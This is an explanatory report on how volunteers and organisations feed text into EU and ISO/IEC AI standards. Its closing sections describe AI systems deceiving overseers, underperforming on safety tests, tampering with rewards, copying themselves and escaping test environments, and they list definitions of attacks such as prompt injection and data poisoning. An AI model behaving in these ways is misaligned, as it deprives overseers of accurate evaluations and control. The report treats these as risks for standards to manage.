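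EN 18286 was cited 349 days after its public enquiry began. At that pace, another draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited before the first high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027. Drafts already in enquiry during 2026 have a fair chance of meeting that date. Any that enter enquiry in 2027 will have to be completed faster, which will probably leave less time to discuss outsiders' comments.

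### A proposal to let in outside specifications

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the EU's rules on standard-setting, which it hopes will cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would let other standards organisations contribute and allow wider use of external technical specifications under defined conditions. Companies could also use interim results from the standards bodies to support a claim of conformity.

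This could help open communities more than another seat on a committee would, since a finished specification might count towards compliance without JTC 21 rewriting it. If the conditions allow only established organisations with formal membership to qualify, W3C would have a much better chance than a loose group of AI safety researchers. The European Parliament and the EU governments still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late to change how JTC 21 finishes its current drafts.

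## Ways into ISO and IEC standards on AI

Developers outside Europe can take part directly in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI, because countries such as India and the United States belong to ISO. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. Some later become European standards, so developers can also contribute indirectly to JTC 21's work through SC 42.

SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO's website listed 31 participating countries, 16 observers and six published standards. By November 2025, the subcommittee had 39 standards and 46 projects, while JTC 21 had 15 standards and 27 projects, according to the *Technical Standardization Data Sheet* (2025) from ILNAS, Luxembourg's national standards body.

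Several of the projects relate to AI safety. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a presentation by the US standards agency NIST, lists a series on testing AI, with two parts on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). It also lists a data schema for reporting AI incidents, which a NIST employee edits. An SC 42 working group is drafting the schema, though a community could have written one itself and offered it for adoption, as with the PAS route.

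### Joining through a country

Danish Standards' *Communicating how to become a member of the ISO work* calls nomination by a national body the "simplest and quickest" way in. Experts apply in the country where they live. After the national body registers them, they can read the committee's documents and attend its meetings. They influence their country's vote through its national committee, also called a mirror committee. The American mirror committee for SC 42 is INCITS/AI.

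A single membership can give access to both SC 42 and JTC 21, as it does for delegates to Luxembourg's AI committee, who numbered 23 in November 2025. According to *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024), anyone in Denmark can join through the mirror committee. SC 42 and JTC 21 share texts and some people. Hilding, for example, was secretary of JTC 21 while also a convenor in SC 42.

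Small countries have more weight in SC 42, where each participating country has one vote, than in European votes, which take population into account. If the 31 countries that participated in 2020 all voted on a draft and nobody else did, eight votes against would block it, even if all eight countries were the size of Denmark, because they would exceed a quarter of the total. A researcher who persuades a small national committee therefore gains more voting power in SC 42 than in JTC 21.

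### Joining through an organisation

An organisation can apply to become a liaison instead. Danish Standards describes this option as open to non-profits that operate globally. ISO and IEC have three categories of liaison, none of which can vote:

- **Category A** is for organisations that contribute to most of a committee's work. They receive its documents, attend its meetings, send experts to its working groups and can propose new projects.
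- **Category B** is for organisations that only want to stay informed. They receive reports on the work.
- **Category C** is for organisations that contribute to a particular working group. Their experts can help write its text but have no general role in the parent committee.

An organisation that wants to contribute to a single specialist text needs only category C liaison. Category A suits an organisation that wants to start projects or follow the whole programme, but the organisation will need staff or very committed volunteers to read the documents.

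The committee's participating countries vote on applications. As an example of the time involved, *All Resolutions* from ISO/TC 154, ISO's committee on business documents, records a ballot resolution dated 7 February 2025 on a category A application, with effect from 21 April. That is about ten weeks, not counting the time the organisation spent preparing its application.

ISO/IEC JTC 1 says about 120 organisations work with it and its subcommittees, including American Express and an association of users of the programming language Ada. An informal group without a legal entity would find it hard to join them. The European Commission has noted that even the Annex III organisations, which receive EU grants, have difficulty contributing to international standards, partly because the work is long and costly.

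### From a proposal to a published standard

An international standard normally passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start | 8 to 12 weeks |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | Several months or more |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment and the experts revise | 8 to 16 weeks per round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote and comment | 12 weeks, after up to 8 for translation |
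| Final approval | Countries vote yes or no; the committee can sometimes skip this stage | 8 weeks |

ISO plans for 18, 24 or 36 months from the approval of a project to publication. The middle stages can be slow. Experts were already preparing the joint standard on AI system logs in August 2024, and its enquiry closed in February 2026, more than 17 months later.

A proposal to a committee of SC 42's size needs a two-thirds majority and at least five participating countries willing to name experts. Many good ideas fail on the second condition, but open communities are better placed to meet it because their members often live in several countries. Five members from different countries who each joined their national mirror committee could supply the experts for a project that no single country would staff.

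When a subject is too unsettled for a full standard, SC 42 can publish a technical specification, which needs less agreement, or a technical report, which contains information but no requirements. In 2024 it published a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Researchers can use these documents to circulate a method early, though the documents carry less weight than a full standard. For example, JTC 21 had adopted an SC 42 technical report on the robustness of neural networks but still needed another document to answer the Commission's request.

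### How an ISO text becomes a European one

ISO and CEN agreed in Vienna in 1991 to share work and avoid writing the same standard twice. IEC and CENELEC have a similar agreement. Hilding and Fischer summarise the principle behind the Vienna Agreement as "international first", meaning that Europe should use an international standard where one meets its needs and write its own where none does.

A European committee can put a finished ISO/IEC text to a vote of the European national bodies. If they approve it, the text becomes a European standard with "EN" in front of its number. The international and European bodies can also develop a text together and vote on it in parallel. One side leads the drafting, and the other comments at the agreed stages.

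A dashboard of JTC 21's projects, which ETUC published in its September 2024 newsletter, shows that JTC 21 had adopted SC 42's standards on AI terminology, risk management guidance and the data life cycle. SC 42 was leading joint work with JTC 21 on system logs, transparency and natural language processing. JTC 21 was writing other standards itself, including the ones on risk management and bias.

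Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, their members must publish it nationally and withdraw conflicting national standards. They don't have to do this for an ISO standard that CEN and CENELEC haven't adopted. Adoption alone, however, gives companies no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. JTC 21 adopted SC 42's guidance on AI risk management but still had to write a separate risk management standard for the Act.

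ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard, may be the most influential of the adopted texts because other standards rely on its definitions. It defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD and the AI Act refer instead to "explicit or implicit objectives". The ISO wording does not exclude a model that has learned a goal its developers never intended, but it has no term for that goal. A researcher who wanted later standards to cover the problem clearly could start with the definitions, which SC 42 has been amending to cover generative AI.

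### JTC 21 goes its own way

By September 2024, JTC 21 had declined to develop two of its most important standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC. The trustworthiness standard at the time included human oversight, accuracy and robustness. ETUC's newsletter attributes the decision to "the specificities of the European context".

The decision made legal sense, because a joint standard would have needed the agreement of countries that do not apply the AI Act, and they would have had little reason to accept clauses written around its articles. After the decision, contributors to SC 42 could no longer expect a good paragraph on these subjects to reach Europe automatically, because somebody would have to propose it again in JTC 21.

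The Commission likewise rejected ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management system standard, as a way to meet the AI Act's quality management duty, partly because of how the standard defines risk. ISO management standards define risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it in terms of harm, and this difference can change what a company does.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Each year it ranks 200 qualified people too low because illness left a gap in their employment history. Two of them bring successful claims, which cost the company €50,000 each, or €100,000 in total. The company considers two remedies:

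- It could retrain and retest the software for €400,000 a year. This would reduce the errors to 20 and the expected cost of claims to €10,000.
- It could spend €20,000 on new contracts that make employers pay for any claims. Its own expected cost would fall to zero, but the software would still make 200 errors.

If the company considers only its financial objectives, it will choose the contracts, which cost €20,000 and save €100,000. Retraining would cost €400,000 and save €90,000. Under the AI Act's definition, however, the contracts reduce no risk, because as many applicants suffer the same harm. Retraining removes nine-tenths of the errors, and the company must then judge whether the remaining 20 are acceptable.

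A company applying ISO/IEC 42001 could well choose retraining. The standard requires companies to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society, and a company can make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives. But each company sets its own criteria for accepting risks. A certificate shows that the company manages risks systematically, but a regulator also needs to know whether the applicants are protected.

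According to JTC 21's dashboard, the European quality management standard, EN 18286, built on several ISO/IEC documents, including 42001. According to the same dashboard, 42001 itself would not be harmonised, and JTC 21 had approved a project to adopt it, despite Belgium's opposition, but might no longer need it. SC 42's work therefore influenced EN 18286, the first standard cited under the AI Act, but only after European drafters had reworked it.

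### NIST's zero drafts

In the United States, outsiders can also influence a text before it reaches any formal committee. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Standards Zero Drafts project in March 2025. A zero draft is a nearly complete proposal for a standard, which NIST writes with public input and then offers to a formal standards body. In the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, project leader Dunietz explains that people had repeatedly told NIST that they needed some AI standards quickly and that more kinds of experts should help write them.

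NIST offered four topics and chose two: documentation of AI models and datasets, and AI testing. For each, it planned to publish an outline, collect comments, write a draft and revise it after further comments. The finished text would go to INCITS/AI, which could propose it to SC 42 as a new project.

Commenting requires no appointment or fee. People can email NIST a list of concerns, a marked-up document or replacement wording, and organisations can host listening sessions. Submissions become part of the public record, which makes it easier to compare what people asked for with what NIST wrote.

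NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) drew responses from different kinds of groups. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) offered the technical expertise of the forum's member companies, which develop advanced AI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI* (2025) came from a coalition that includes the League of Women Voters and the National Urban League. Both letters are dated 12 September 2025, the deadline for comments. The process reached people outside the usual committees, though both respondents are established organisations rather than unpaid individuals.

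The testing outline proposed a general framework that would define terms such as "verification" and help organisations choose suitable tests. It would leave particular methods to an appendix because the field was changing too fast, so a researcher with a new test for deception could at best get it into that appendix. The outline warns that some characteristics of systems based on large language models probably cannot be established with complete certainty. If that warning stays in the final version, it could discourage companies from presenting a passed test as proof of safety.

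In September 2025, NIST published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole AI systems (CADE, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*). In the first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), Amironesei and Dunietz instead covered only datasets and models because they considered practices for documenting whole systems less mature.

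The draft's definition of a model leaves out a good deal that matters for safety, such as the separate filters a chatbot may depend on to block dangerous answers. But NIST explained its reasons publicly and asked reviewers how it could include more components without having to cover entire systems. Confidential working groups rarely give people whose comments they reject such a clear invitation to try again.

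The draft also lets others extend its templates through "profiles", which add fields or requirements for particular purposes. An open community could write a profile for safety tests without persuading SC 42 to change the main text.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the July 2026 text as the project's first document. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST said the next revision might be the final one. The testing standard was still an outline at the end of July. No public record up to early December shows that NIST had submitted either text to INCITS/AI, so the work had not yet led to a formal standard or even a confirmed SC 42 project.

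It is too early to say whether zero drafts save time. NIST took 16 months to produce its first full draft. If the documentation text reached SC 42 in early 2027 and spent two or three years there, it would appear in 2029 or 2030. A well-prepared text might pass through the early stages faster, but other countries can still rewrite it. Amironesei and Dunietz say NIST will be "just one voice among many" in both committees. NIST does not expect to maintain the document.

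### Where a volunteer's time goes furthest

A person with a few days to spare can contribute most to a zero draft. They can propose exact wording without joining anything, and NIST is looking for material while the text can still change. But they cannot defend that wording later unless they also join a national committee.

A national mirror committee is the better choice for someone who can give several hours a month for two or three years. It offers a say in a country's vote and, in Europe, often access to JTC 21. Liaison status makes more sense for an organisation that already has members in many countries and a text to contribute, since those members then don't have to seek separate nominations.

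The choice between SC 42 and JTC 21 should depend on what the text covers. Definitions, documentation templates and incident formats suit SC 42, because companies can use them in many countries and Europe has been willing to adopt such material. Rules on which risks a provider may accept, or when a person must be able to intervene, belong in JTC 21 if the aim is to affect compliance with the AI Act. An SC 42 text on those subjects could still help the European drafters, but they have shown that they will write the final duties themselves.

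Neither committee can make an immature method ready for standardisation. In its 2026 presentation, NIST listed terminology and testing methods among the topics that were urgent and ready, but said interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, still needed significant foundational work. Someone with a promising way to detect hidden goals in a model would probably do more good now by testing it on more models and publishing the results than by spending three years in a working group.

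## The OWASP AI Exchange and the standards on AI security

The best-documented case of volunteers' text entering formal AI standards is in AI security, the protection of AI systems from attackers. OWASP's AI Exchange, an online guide to the subject, has contributed to prEN 18282, JTC 21's draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, and to ISO/IEC 27090, a guidance standard published in October 2026. Most of the evidence for its influence comes from the project and its founder, who have a stake in the claim, but parts of both standards are public, so readers can partly check it.

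### A guide that anyone may copy

In October 2022, Rob van der Veer of the Dutch firm Software Improvement Group started the guide that he renamed the AI Exchange a year later. It describes attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. In data poisoning, for instance, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false. In evasion, the attacker disguises an input, such as an image, so that the model misjudges it. In prompt injection, the attacker slips instructions into text that a language model reads. For each threat, the Exchange lists countermeasures, which it calls "controls". One control limits how often a user can query a model, which slows down anyone trying to copy it.

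The guide is currently 383 pages long, according to OWASP's *AI Exchange*. Anyone can propose a change on GitHub, but the project screens applicants to its group of authors. That group had more than 170 members by August 2026, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*.

Unlike most OWASP texts, the Exchange uses CC0, a waiver that lets anyone reuse the text without permission or credit. This suits the aim in OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter*, which is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". A committee can copy a page into a standard that CEN or ISO will sell, and the Exchange can still offer the same page for free. But OWASP's influence is hard to trace because nobody has to record where a sentence came from.

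### From Dutch expert to liaison organisation

Van der Veer represented the Dutch national body in JTC 21's Working Group 5, which writes the cybersecurity standard, and brought it text from the Exchange. On an early project page, OWASP asked for contributions to the AI Act standard "towards mid-December", evidently of 2023, and said it needed help urgently.

In January 2024 OWASP applied to become a liaison organisation. Van der Veer (2024), in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, told OWASP's board in May that the national members of CEN and CENELEC had voted on the application and approved it after six weeks. OWASP then had to sign an agreement form, and in early July it was still waiting for confirmation that the signature had arrived.

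OWASP paid about $700 a year for each working group and in return gained the usual rights of a liaison organisation. The fee was clearly not the obstacle, since a consultant can charge more than that for a day's work.

Van der Veer already had most of these rights as a Dutch expert, but he gave the board several reasons for wanting OWASP to have its own status. OWASP's involvement had depended completely on him. Some people in the European committees had asked what OWASP was, and had not always taken it seriously because it was not an official standards organisation. If OWASP became a liaison, its text would no longer count as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing", and he could bring colleagues to meetings or send a substitute. He also told the board that he expected the publicity to be good for OWASP's brand and its members' motivation.

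The board then had to decide who would do the work. Its treasurer, Bil Corry, asked whether OWASP needed a committee, a mailing list or a call for volunteers. The board chose to set up a coordinating project. Van der Veer declined to join because he wanted to keep his time for Working Group 5, ISO/IEC 27090 and the Exchange, whose group of experts had grown from 35 to 50 in five weeks. He recruited two other people for the committee.

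His advice to the board included one bad guess. In May 2024 he thought work on the Cyber Resilience Act was so far along that there was "probably no time for influence", but open-source developers were still commenting on drafts of that law's standards in early 2026.

Van der Veer remained central after the liaison was established. OWASP reports that the EU member states elected him co-editor of the cybersecurity standard. An editor cannot overrule the working group but drafts the wording that everyone else responds to, which gives him more influence than the right to submit comments would.

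### The claim of verbatim adoption

In *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*, a February 2024 talk at the International Telecommunication Union, van der Veer said that JTC 21 had "adopted verbatim" content from the Exchange for the AI Act. The same slide listed CEN/CENELEC among the project's active liaisons, although OWASP had applied only a month earlier.

The claim may well have been true of a working draft at the time, though outsiders could not check it because working drafts are confidential. But DIN dates the start of the prEN 18282 project to 5 November 2024, almost nine months after the talk, and the text changed a lot after that.

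The working group approved a draft, which went to the Commission and the member countries for consultation on 7 February 2025. Nine days later, in *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) proposed a press campaign for March, when the consultation results were due. Its message would be that OWASP's practitioners keep standards practical. Board members liked the plan. The Commission's objections to the draft led to a rewrite in late 2025. JTC 21 submitted the new version to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date shown in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*.

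Some rewriting was inevitable because the Exchange is a handbook of things to consider, whereas a harmonised standard has to state what a provider must do and how an assessor can check that it has been done. The Exchange's list of contributors credits one person, Lodewijk Bergmans, with "normativity input" for the AI Act, which presumably means help with this conversion.

OWASP also measures its influence by the number of pages it contributes. In an August 2025 snapshot of the Exchange, it reported contributing 50 pages to the AI Act standard and 70 to ISO/IEC 27090. A year later it gave 70 for each. These figures cannot be the amount of OWASP text in the standards, because the drafts are too short. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090, which DIN's publisher lists as ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), had only 46 pages. In prEN 18282, the draft AI Act standard, the main requirements take up about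 26 pages and the bibliography starts on page 55. The 70 pages must be what OWASP submitted, and the committees cut, condensed or replaced much of it.

### Comparing the texts

Similarity between the Exchange and a standard does not show which came first. OWASP's roadmap includes a project to bring its research for the AI Act standard back into the Exchange, and the guide's introduction claims "complete alignment" with both standards. A fair comparison therefore needs an older version of the Exchange. The table compares the threats on van der Veer's February 2024 slides with the headings and definitions in the European draft, and with the threats that *ISO/IEC 27090*, a summary on the specialist website ISO27001security, lists for the international standard.

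| AI Exchange, February 2024 | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model poisoning | Poisoning of data and models | Data poisoning and model poisoning, in separate clauses |
| Evasion | Evasion | Adversarial attacks or model evasion |
| Model inversion and membership inference (extracting facts about the training data) | The same pair | Examples of confidentiality attacks |
| Model theft | Model stealing | Model extraction, another example of a confidentiality attack |
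| Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Defined, but with no clause of its own |
| Model output that contains an injection attack | Output injection | No heading of its own |
| No matching category | No matching category in the summary | Model flaws |

The international standard resembles the Exchange more closely. Its first annex maps attacks to the stages of an AI system's life and to the assets they affect, much as a table in van der Veer's slides does. The most telling match is output injection, in which a model's answer carries an attack on the software that receives it. Web security specialists would think of this problem sooner than machine-learning researchers. But the ISO work also began in 2022, and van der Veer took part in it, so ideas could have passed in either direction.

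The main clauses of prEN 18282 follow Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires measures, where appropriate, "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft has a clause for each of these threats and divides each clause by the five verbs. As a result, "control" means a measure that limits the consequences of an attack, whereas in the Exchange it means any countermeasure. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the enquiry draft, has about a page on threats to generative AI. OWASP considers prompt injection the key threat in most AI agent systems, so the Exchange would probably have given it far more space.

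The annexes to the European draft look more like the Exchange. One recommends an AI management system, good software engineering in AI development, and attention to AI in the organisation's information security management, all of which the Exchange's first group of controls also covers. However, this annex is not binding, and existing ISO/IEC standards cover the same three programmes, including one on the AI life cycle whose lead author was van der Veer. A second, binding annex lists AI-specific assets. Like the draft, the Exchange defines its scope by threats to such assets and leaves ordinary IT security to other guides.

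Shared wording is harder to find. In May 2024 OWASP's *Threats through use* described evasion as input designed to make a model "behave in an unwanted way". The European draft uses "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake", which is almost exactly the AI Act's phrase. The first 37 definitions in the European draft cite EU law or ISO/IEC documents, or give no source, and none credits OWASP. Its definition of data poisoning is slightly edited from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so if OWASP's contributors helped write that definition, their wording reached the European draft through the ISO/IEC one.

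Researchers were also using many of the terms, including evasion, poisoning and membership inference, years before any of the three texts appeared, and any competent group would have included them. OWASP's claim to have "shaped" the two standards is therefore plausible for ISO/IEC 27090. For the European draft, the public evidence supports a narrower claim, that the Exchange gave the drafters working material and an experienced editor after legislators had already chosen the main headings.

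### Who the contributors are

OWASP lists 83 people from 25 countries who have worked on the Exchange. Of the 65 whose country appears, 27 are in the United States, six in Germany, four in the United Kingdom and three in India. The Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and Turkey have two each, and 17 other countries have one each. Only 19 of the 65 are in the EU, although the guide contributes to an EU standard.

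OWASP's list gives an outside employer for 48 people. It does not describe what the employers do, so the following count involves some judgement.

| Employer's main business | People |
|---|---|
| Consultancy, IT services or software assessment | 10 |
| Other industries, such as banking, defence and HR software | 10 |
| Security products | 8 |
| Universities and research institutes | 7 |
| Developers of AI models (OpenAI and IBM) | 2 |
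| Other or unclear | 11 |
| No outside employer named | 35 |

Security vendors and consultancies account for 18 of the 48. They can expect business from a standard that makes companies test and protect their models, and some security firms also fund the project. OWASP's sponsorship page lists Straiker, which sells protection for AI applications and employs one of the contributors, as the project's gold sponsor. Banks and other users of AI, by contrast, benefit from duties that are clear and cheap to meet. The list includes one person from OpenAI and one from IBM, but nobody from the other big model developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

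Not everyone on the list wrote about security. One person improved the design of the contribution page, and another fixed formatting. One entry stands for a team in Greece, and the total is less than half the number of authors OWASP reports, so the list is a rough guide to who did the work.

### The enquiry and the volunteers' review

The public enquiry on prEN 18282 gave outsiders their first chance to read the draft. In Germany, the enquiry ran from 15 May to 15 July 2026, and DIN (2026) sold the text from €149.80. In June, the Lithuanian page for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) still showed no comments. Danish Standards and four other Nordic standards bodies held a webinar on 22 June to explain the draft and how to comment on it, as SFS's *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026) announced.

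OWASP organised its own review that summer. It lists 17 participants, including employees of OpenAI, UBS, BNP Paribas, Capgemini and the defence company L3Harris. Nine of them are in the United States and two in Nigeria, and on their own these 11 would have needed a European colleague to submit their comments. A liaison organisation can comment on an enquiry draft itself, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by adamleonsmith about an earlier JTC 21 enquiry. Liaison status, which cost OWASP about $700 a year, therefore allowed the 11 to comment through OWASP despite the country rule.

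There is no public record of what the reviewers proposed or how the working group responded. Any changes they proposed may also have to wait, because if a draft skips the formal vote under the October 2025 measures, CEN and CENELEC will address the comments only in the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that JTC 21 will start preparing that version immediately after publication. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, the first edition that companies use could contain mistakes the volunteers pointed out in the summer of 2026.

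CEN and CENELEC are scheduled to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. If it took as long as EN 18286 did to get from the start of its enquiry to the Official Journal, the Commission would cite it in late April 2027, seven months before the first high-risk rules apply.

SC 27, the information security subcommittee of JTC 1, developed ISO/IEC 27090 and collected comments on a committee draft until March 2024. ISO/IEC published the standard on 14 October 2026, four years after the work began (ISO/IEC, 2026). It gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats.

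### MOSAIC

By 2026 the many guides to AI security had begun to contradict one another. The AI Exchange and the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, invited several publishers of these guides to a forum in Arlington, Virginia. On 21 April they formed MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) names OWASP, SANS, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, the industry coalition CoSAI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning as founding participants.

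MOSAIC's members want to share their plans, agree on definitions of basic terms such as "safety", "security" and "risk", and coordinate on GitHub under OWASP's principles of openness. They do not plan to write another framework. The Exchange contributed a taxonomy that links the terms and controls in different standards. Membership is open to any "mature initiative", which is a looser condition than a national appointment but still excludes individuals.

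Agreeing on definitions is worth the effort. The European draft alone contains two concepts of risk, one from the AI Act that concerns harm and one from the Cyber Resilience Act that concerns loss or disruption from an incident. MOSAIC has no vote in any formal standards body, and none of its founding participants is such a body. But if its members agree on a single definition, a committee looking for wording will have one text to borrow instead of seven.

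### Why the committees took the help

According to van der Veer, CEN and CENELEC needed outside experts because AI security was difficult. He has a stake in this claim, but the Commission also blamed a lack of technical expertise for JTC 21's delays. In 2023, few people understood both machine learning and security well enough to write requirements, and the Exchange had gathered several dozen of them by spring 2024.

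The experts also had a structured text to hand over, which a committee could use as a starting point even if it later replaced most of the sentences. OWASP had no finished product to defend, as it did with CycloneDX, so its contributors could accept heavy editing without seeing it as a defeat. The copyright waiver avoided a negotiation that might have taken months.

Van der Veer's persistence probably mattered as much as the text. He has worked on the Exchange for four years while attending European and ISO meetings, recruiting contributors and persuading OWASP's board to apply for the liaison. His employer lists him as its Chief AI Officer, a role where standards work is presumably useful. The case would be stronger evidence for the liaison route if a succession of ordinary volunteers had achieved the same results. A community that sets up a similar liaison but has nobody like him should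 expect less.

The subject was also unusually easy to agree on. The attacker is an outsider, and a company that protects its model from theft or sabotage serves its own interests as well as its customers'. Where a defence is too immature, the European draft lets a provider use another and justify the choice in its documentation, which makes the requirements easier for companies to accept. The committees also limited their work to hostile acts. JTC 21's draft deals with interference by "unauthorized third parties". The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 27090 still covered security threats and "failures" in AI systems, but the published version covers threats and "compromises". An AI system can fail without any attacker, and its own developer may then be at fault. It is harder for a committee full of developers and their suppliers to write rules about such failures.

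## AI safety researchers as contributors to standards

The AI security standards mostly leave out harm that an AI system causes without an attacker. Some researchers began working on standards because that kind of harm worries them most. They expect AI systems to become far more capable and fear that one could deceive its overseers or pursue a goal its developers never intended.

Some AI safety researchers also expect standards to appear whether or not they contribute. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* ("TAI" is transformative AI) wrote that standards were coming "like it or not" and that regulators would probably rely on them. Another commenter, who had published an earlier report on the subject, saw standards for safety processes as a way to spread good practices and as a precursor to regulation.

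### The AI Standards Lab

The AI Standards Lab is a remote group, open to volunteers, that writes technical text for others to put into standards. Its main publication has six authors. One of them, Koen Holtman, takes part in JTC 21 from the Netherlands and co-wrote the guide by Pouget and colleagues.

In spring 2024, JTC 21's Working Group 2 needed text of this kind for its planned Risk Catalogue, an annex to the risk management standard that would also cover possible harms and remedies. Holtman wrote a style guide for newcomers who wanted to write entries. According to ETUC's May 2024 newsletter, committee experts could share the guide freely with outsiders. Outsiders could then write entries together, and an expert could submit them.

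This works around the confidentiality rules because outsiders submit text but receive none of the draft. However, they don't know what the draft already contains, so they may duplicate existing entries and miss gaps.

The Lab's known funding comes from donors who worry about advanced AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $184,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for the Lab and Holtman Systems Research jointly. That was about 1 per cent of the $19 million recommended in the round. The evaluators seem to have disagreed about the grant's value, since a panel of three recommended $170,000 of the sum, while the main panel of six recommended only $12,000. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a separate grant of $200,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended for work on AI standards and risk management frameworks.

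### A catalogue that anyone may copy

In October 2024, the Lab published its largest piece of reusable text, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) searched the research literature for things that can go wrong with general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. They cite more than 200 works but wrote the descriptions in their own words to avoid copying copyrighted text. They mostly left out measures that ISO/IEC standards on AI management, AI risk and information security already covered.

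Each entry in the catalogue has a label ("risk source" or "risk management measure"), a title and a short description in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook. The definition of "risk" comes from the AI Act and that of "risk source" from ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, so a European drafter has little terminology to adapt. The catalogue itself is under the CC0 waiver, like OWASP's AI Exchange.

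The descriptions explain what each measure is but not when to use it. The entry on red-teaming, for instance, does not recommend that companies do it. This makes the text easier for a divided committee to accept, but the committee must still decide when each measure should be used, which is more contentious.

The authors give no totals. Their headings add up to 109 risk sources and 83 measures, and they label 15 of the measures "experimental".

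| Chapter | Risk sources | Measures | Of which experimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model development | 16 | 11 | 3 |
| Evaluations | 26 | 27 | 6 |
| Attacks and failure modes | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Deployment | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Impacts | 38 | 9 | 1 |

At least one label looks wrong. "Release strategy disagreement between developers" is listed as a measure but describes the danger that one developer releases a model as capable as those its competitors are holding back. The chapters are only meant to help readers find entries. In an appendix, the authors propose a stricter scheme that separates harms from their causes and sorts the causes by, for example, whether a human or an AI triggered them. They prioritize completeness over order but warn that the list is not exhaustive.

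### Deception and loss of control

Most of the entries on alignment concerns are in the chapter on agency. Its 12 risk sources include:

- **Specification gaming**, where a system completes a task in a way the user did not want.
- **Reward tampering**, where it interferes with the process that scores it.
- **Goal misgeneralisation**, where it learns a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions.
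- **Deceptive behaviour**, which has four entries according to cause and effect.
- **Strategic underperformance**, where a model does badly on a safety test so that its developer will release it.
- **Self-proliferation**, where a system copies itself to other computers.

Related entries appear in other chapters. One describes models that hide their reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and another describes systems that break out of a closed test environment.

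The chapter has far fewer remedies than problems. Three of its five measures are experimental, compared with 12 of the 78 in the rest of the catalogue. Their experimental status matters in Europe because the AI Act requires providers to take account of the state of the art. The Commission's standardisation request defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage".

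Gipiškis and colleagues argue that knowledge of the risk sources already belongs to the state of the art, even where the measures do not. If they are right, a standard could require a provider to consider whether its system might deceive people before anyone has a reliable test for it. A provider might respond with only a reassuring paragraph, but even that would give an authority something to check after an accident. Some of the measures may also have matured since 2024, when they were labelled "experimental".

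An appendix on autonomous systems, which the copyright waiver does not cover, is less neutral. It advises providers of general-purpose models to discourage or even prohibit customers from building highly autonomous AI with those models. A committee that included those providers would have struggled to agree on that advice, and the companies behind MCP have since put a good deal of effort into connecting agents to tools.

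### From a research finding to a clause

The entry on goal misgeneralisation shows how much work remains after the Lab has finished. One paper it cites, from 2022, describes the problem in systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good actions. Such a system can seem to pursue the intended goal throughout training, then pursue a different one just as skilfully when conditions change.

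The catalogue turns this into a definition and an example. A chatbot learns to schedule meetings for a user who always meets people in restaurants. When the user asks for an online meeting during the COVID-19 pandemic, the chatbot tries to persuade them that the restaurant is safe. It had learned to book restaurants, when it should have learned to book whatever the user preferred.

A drafter still has to decide who must do what, when, and what evidence they must keep. A clause might read:

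> Before release, the provider shall list the conditions that stayed constant during training but may change in use. For each, the provider shall test the system on at least 200 cases in which that condition has changed, and record how often the system pursues an objective other than the specified one.

Suppose the developer tests the chatbot on 200 requests for online meetings. The chatbot books 170 correctly, sends a broken link in 10 and argues for a restaurant in 20. An ordinary accuracy test would report 30 failures, or 15 per cent. The clause makes the developer report the 20 separately, because in those cases the chatbot was working well towards the wrong goal, and fixing the links would not change that.

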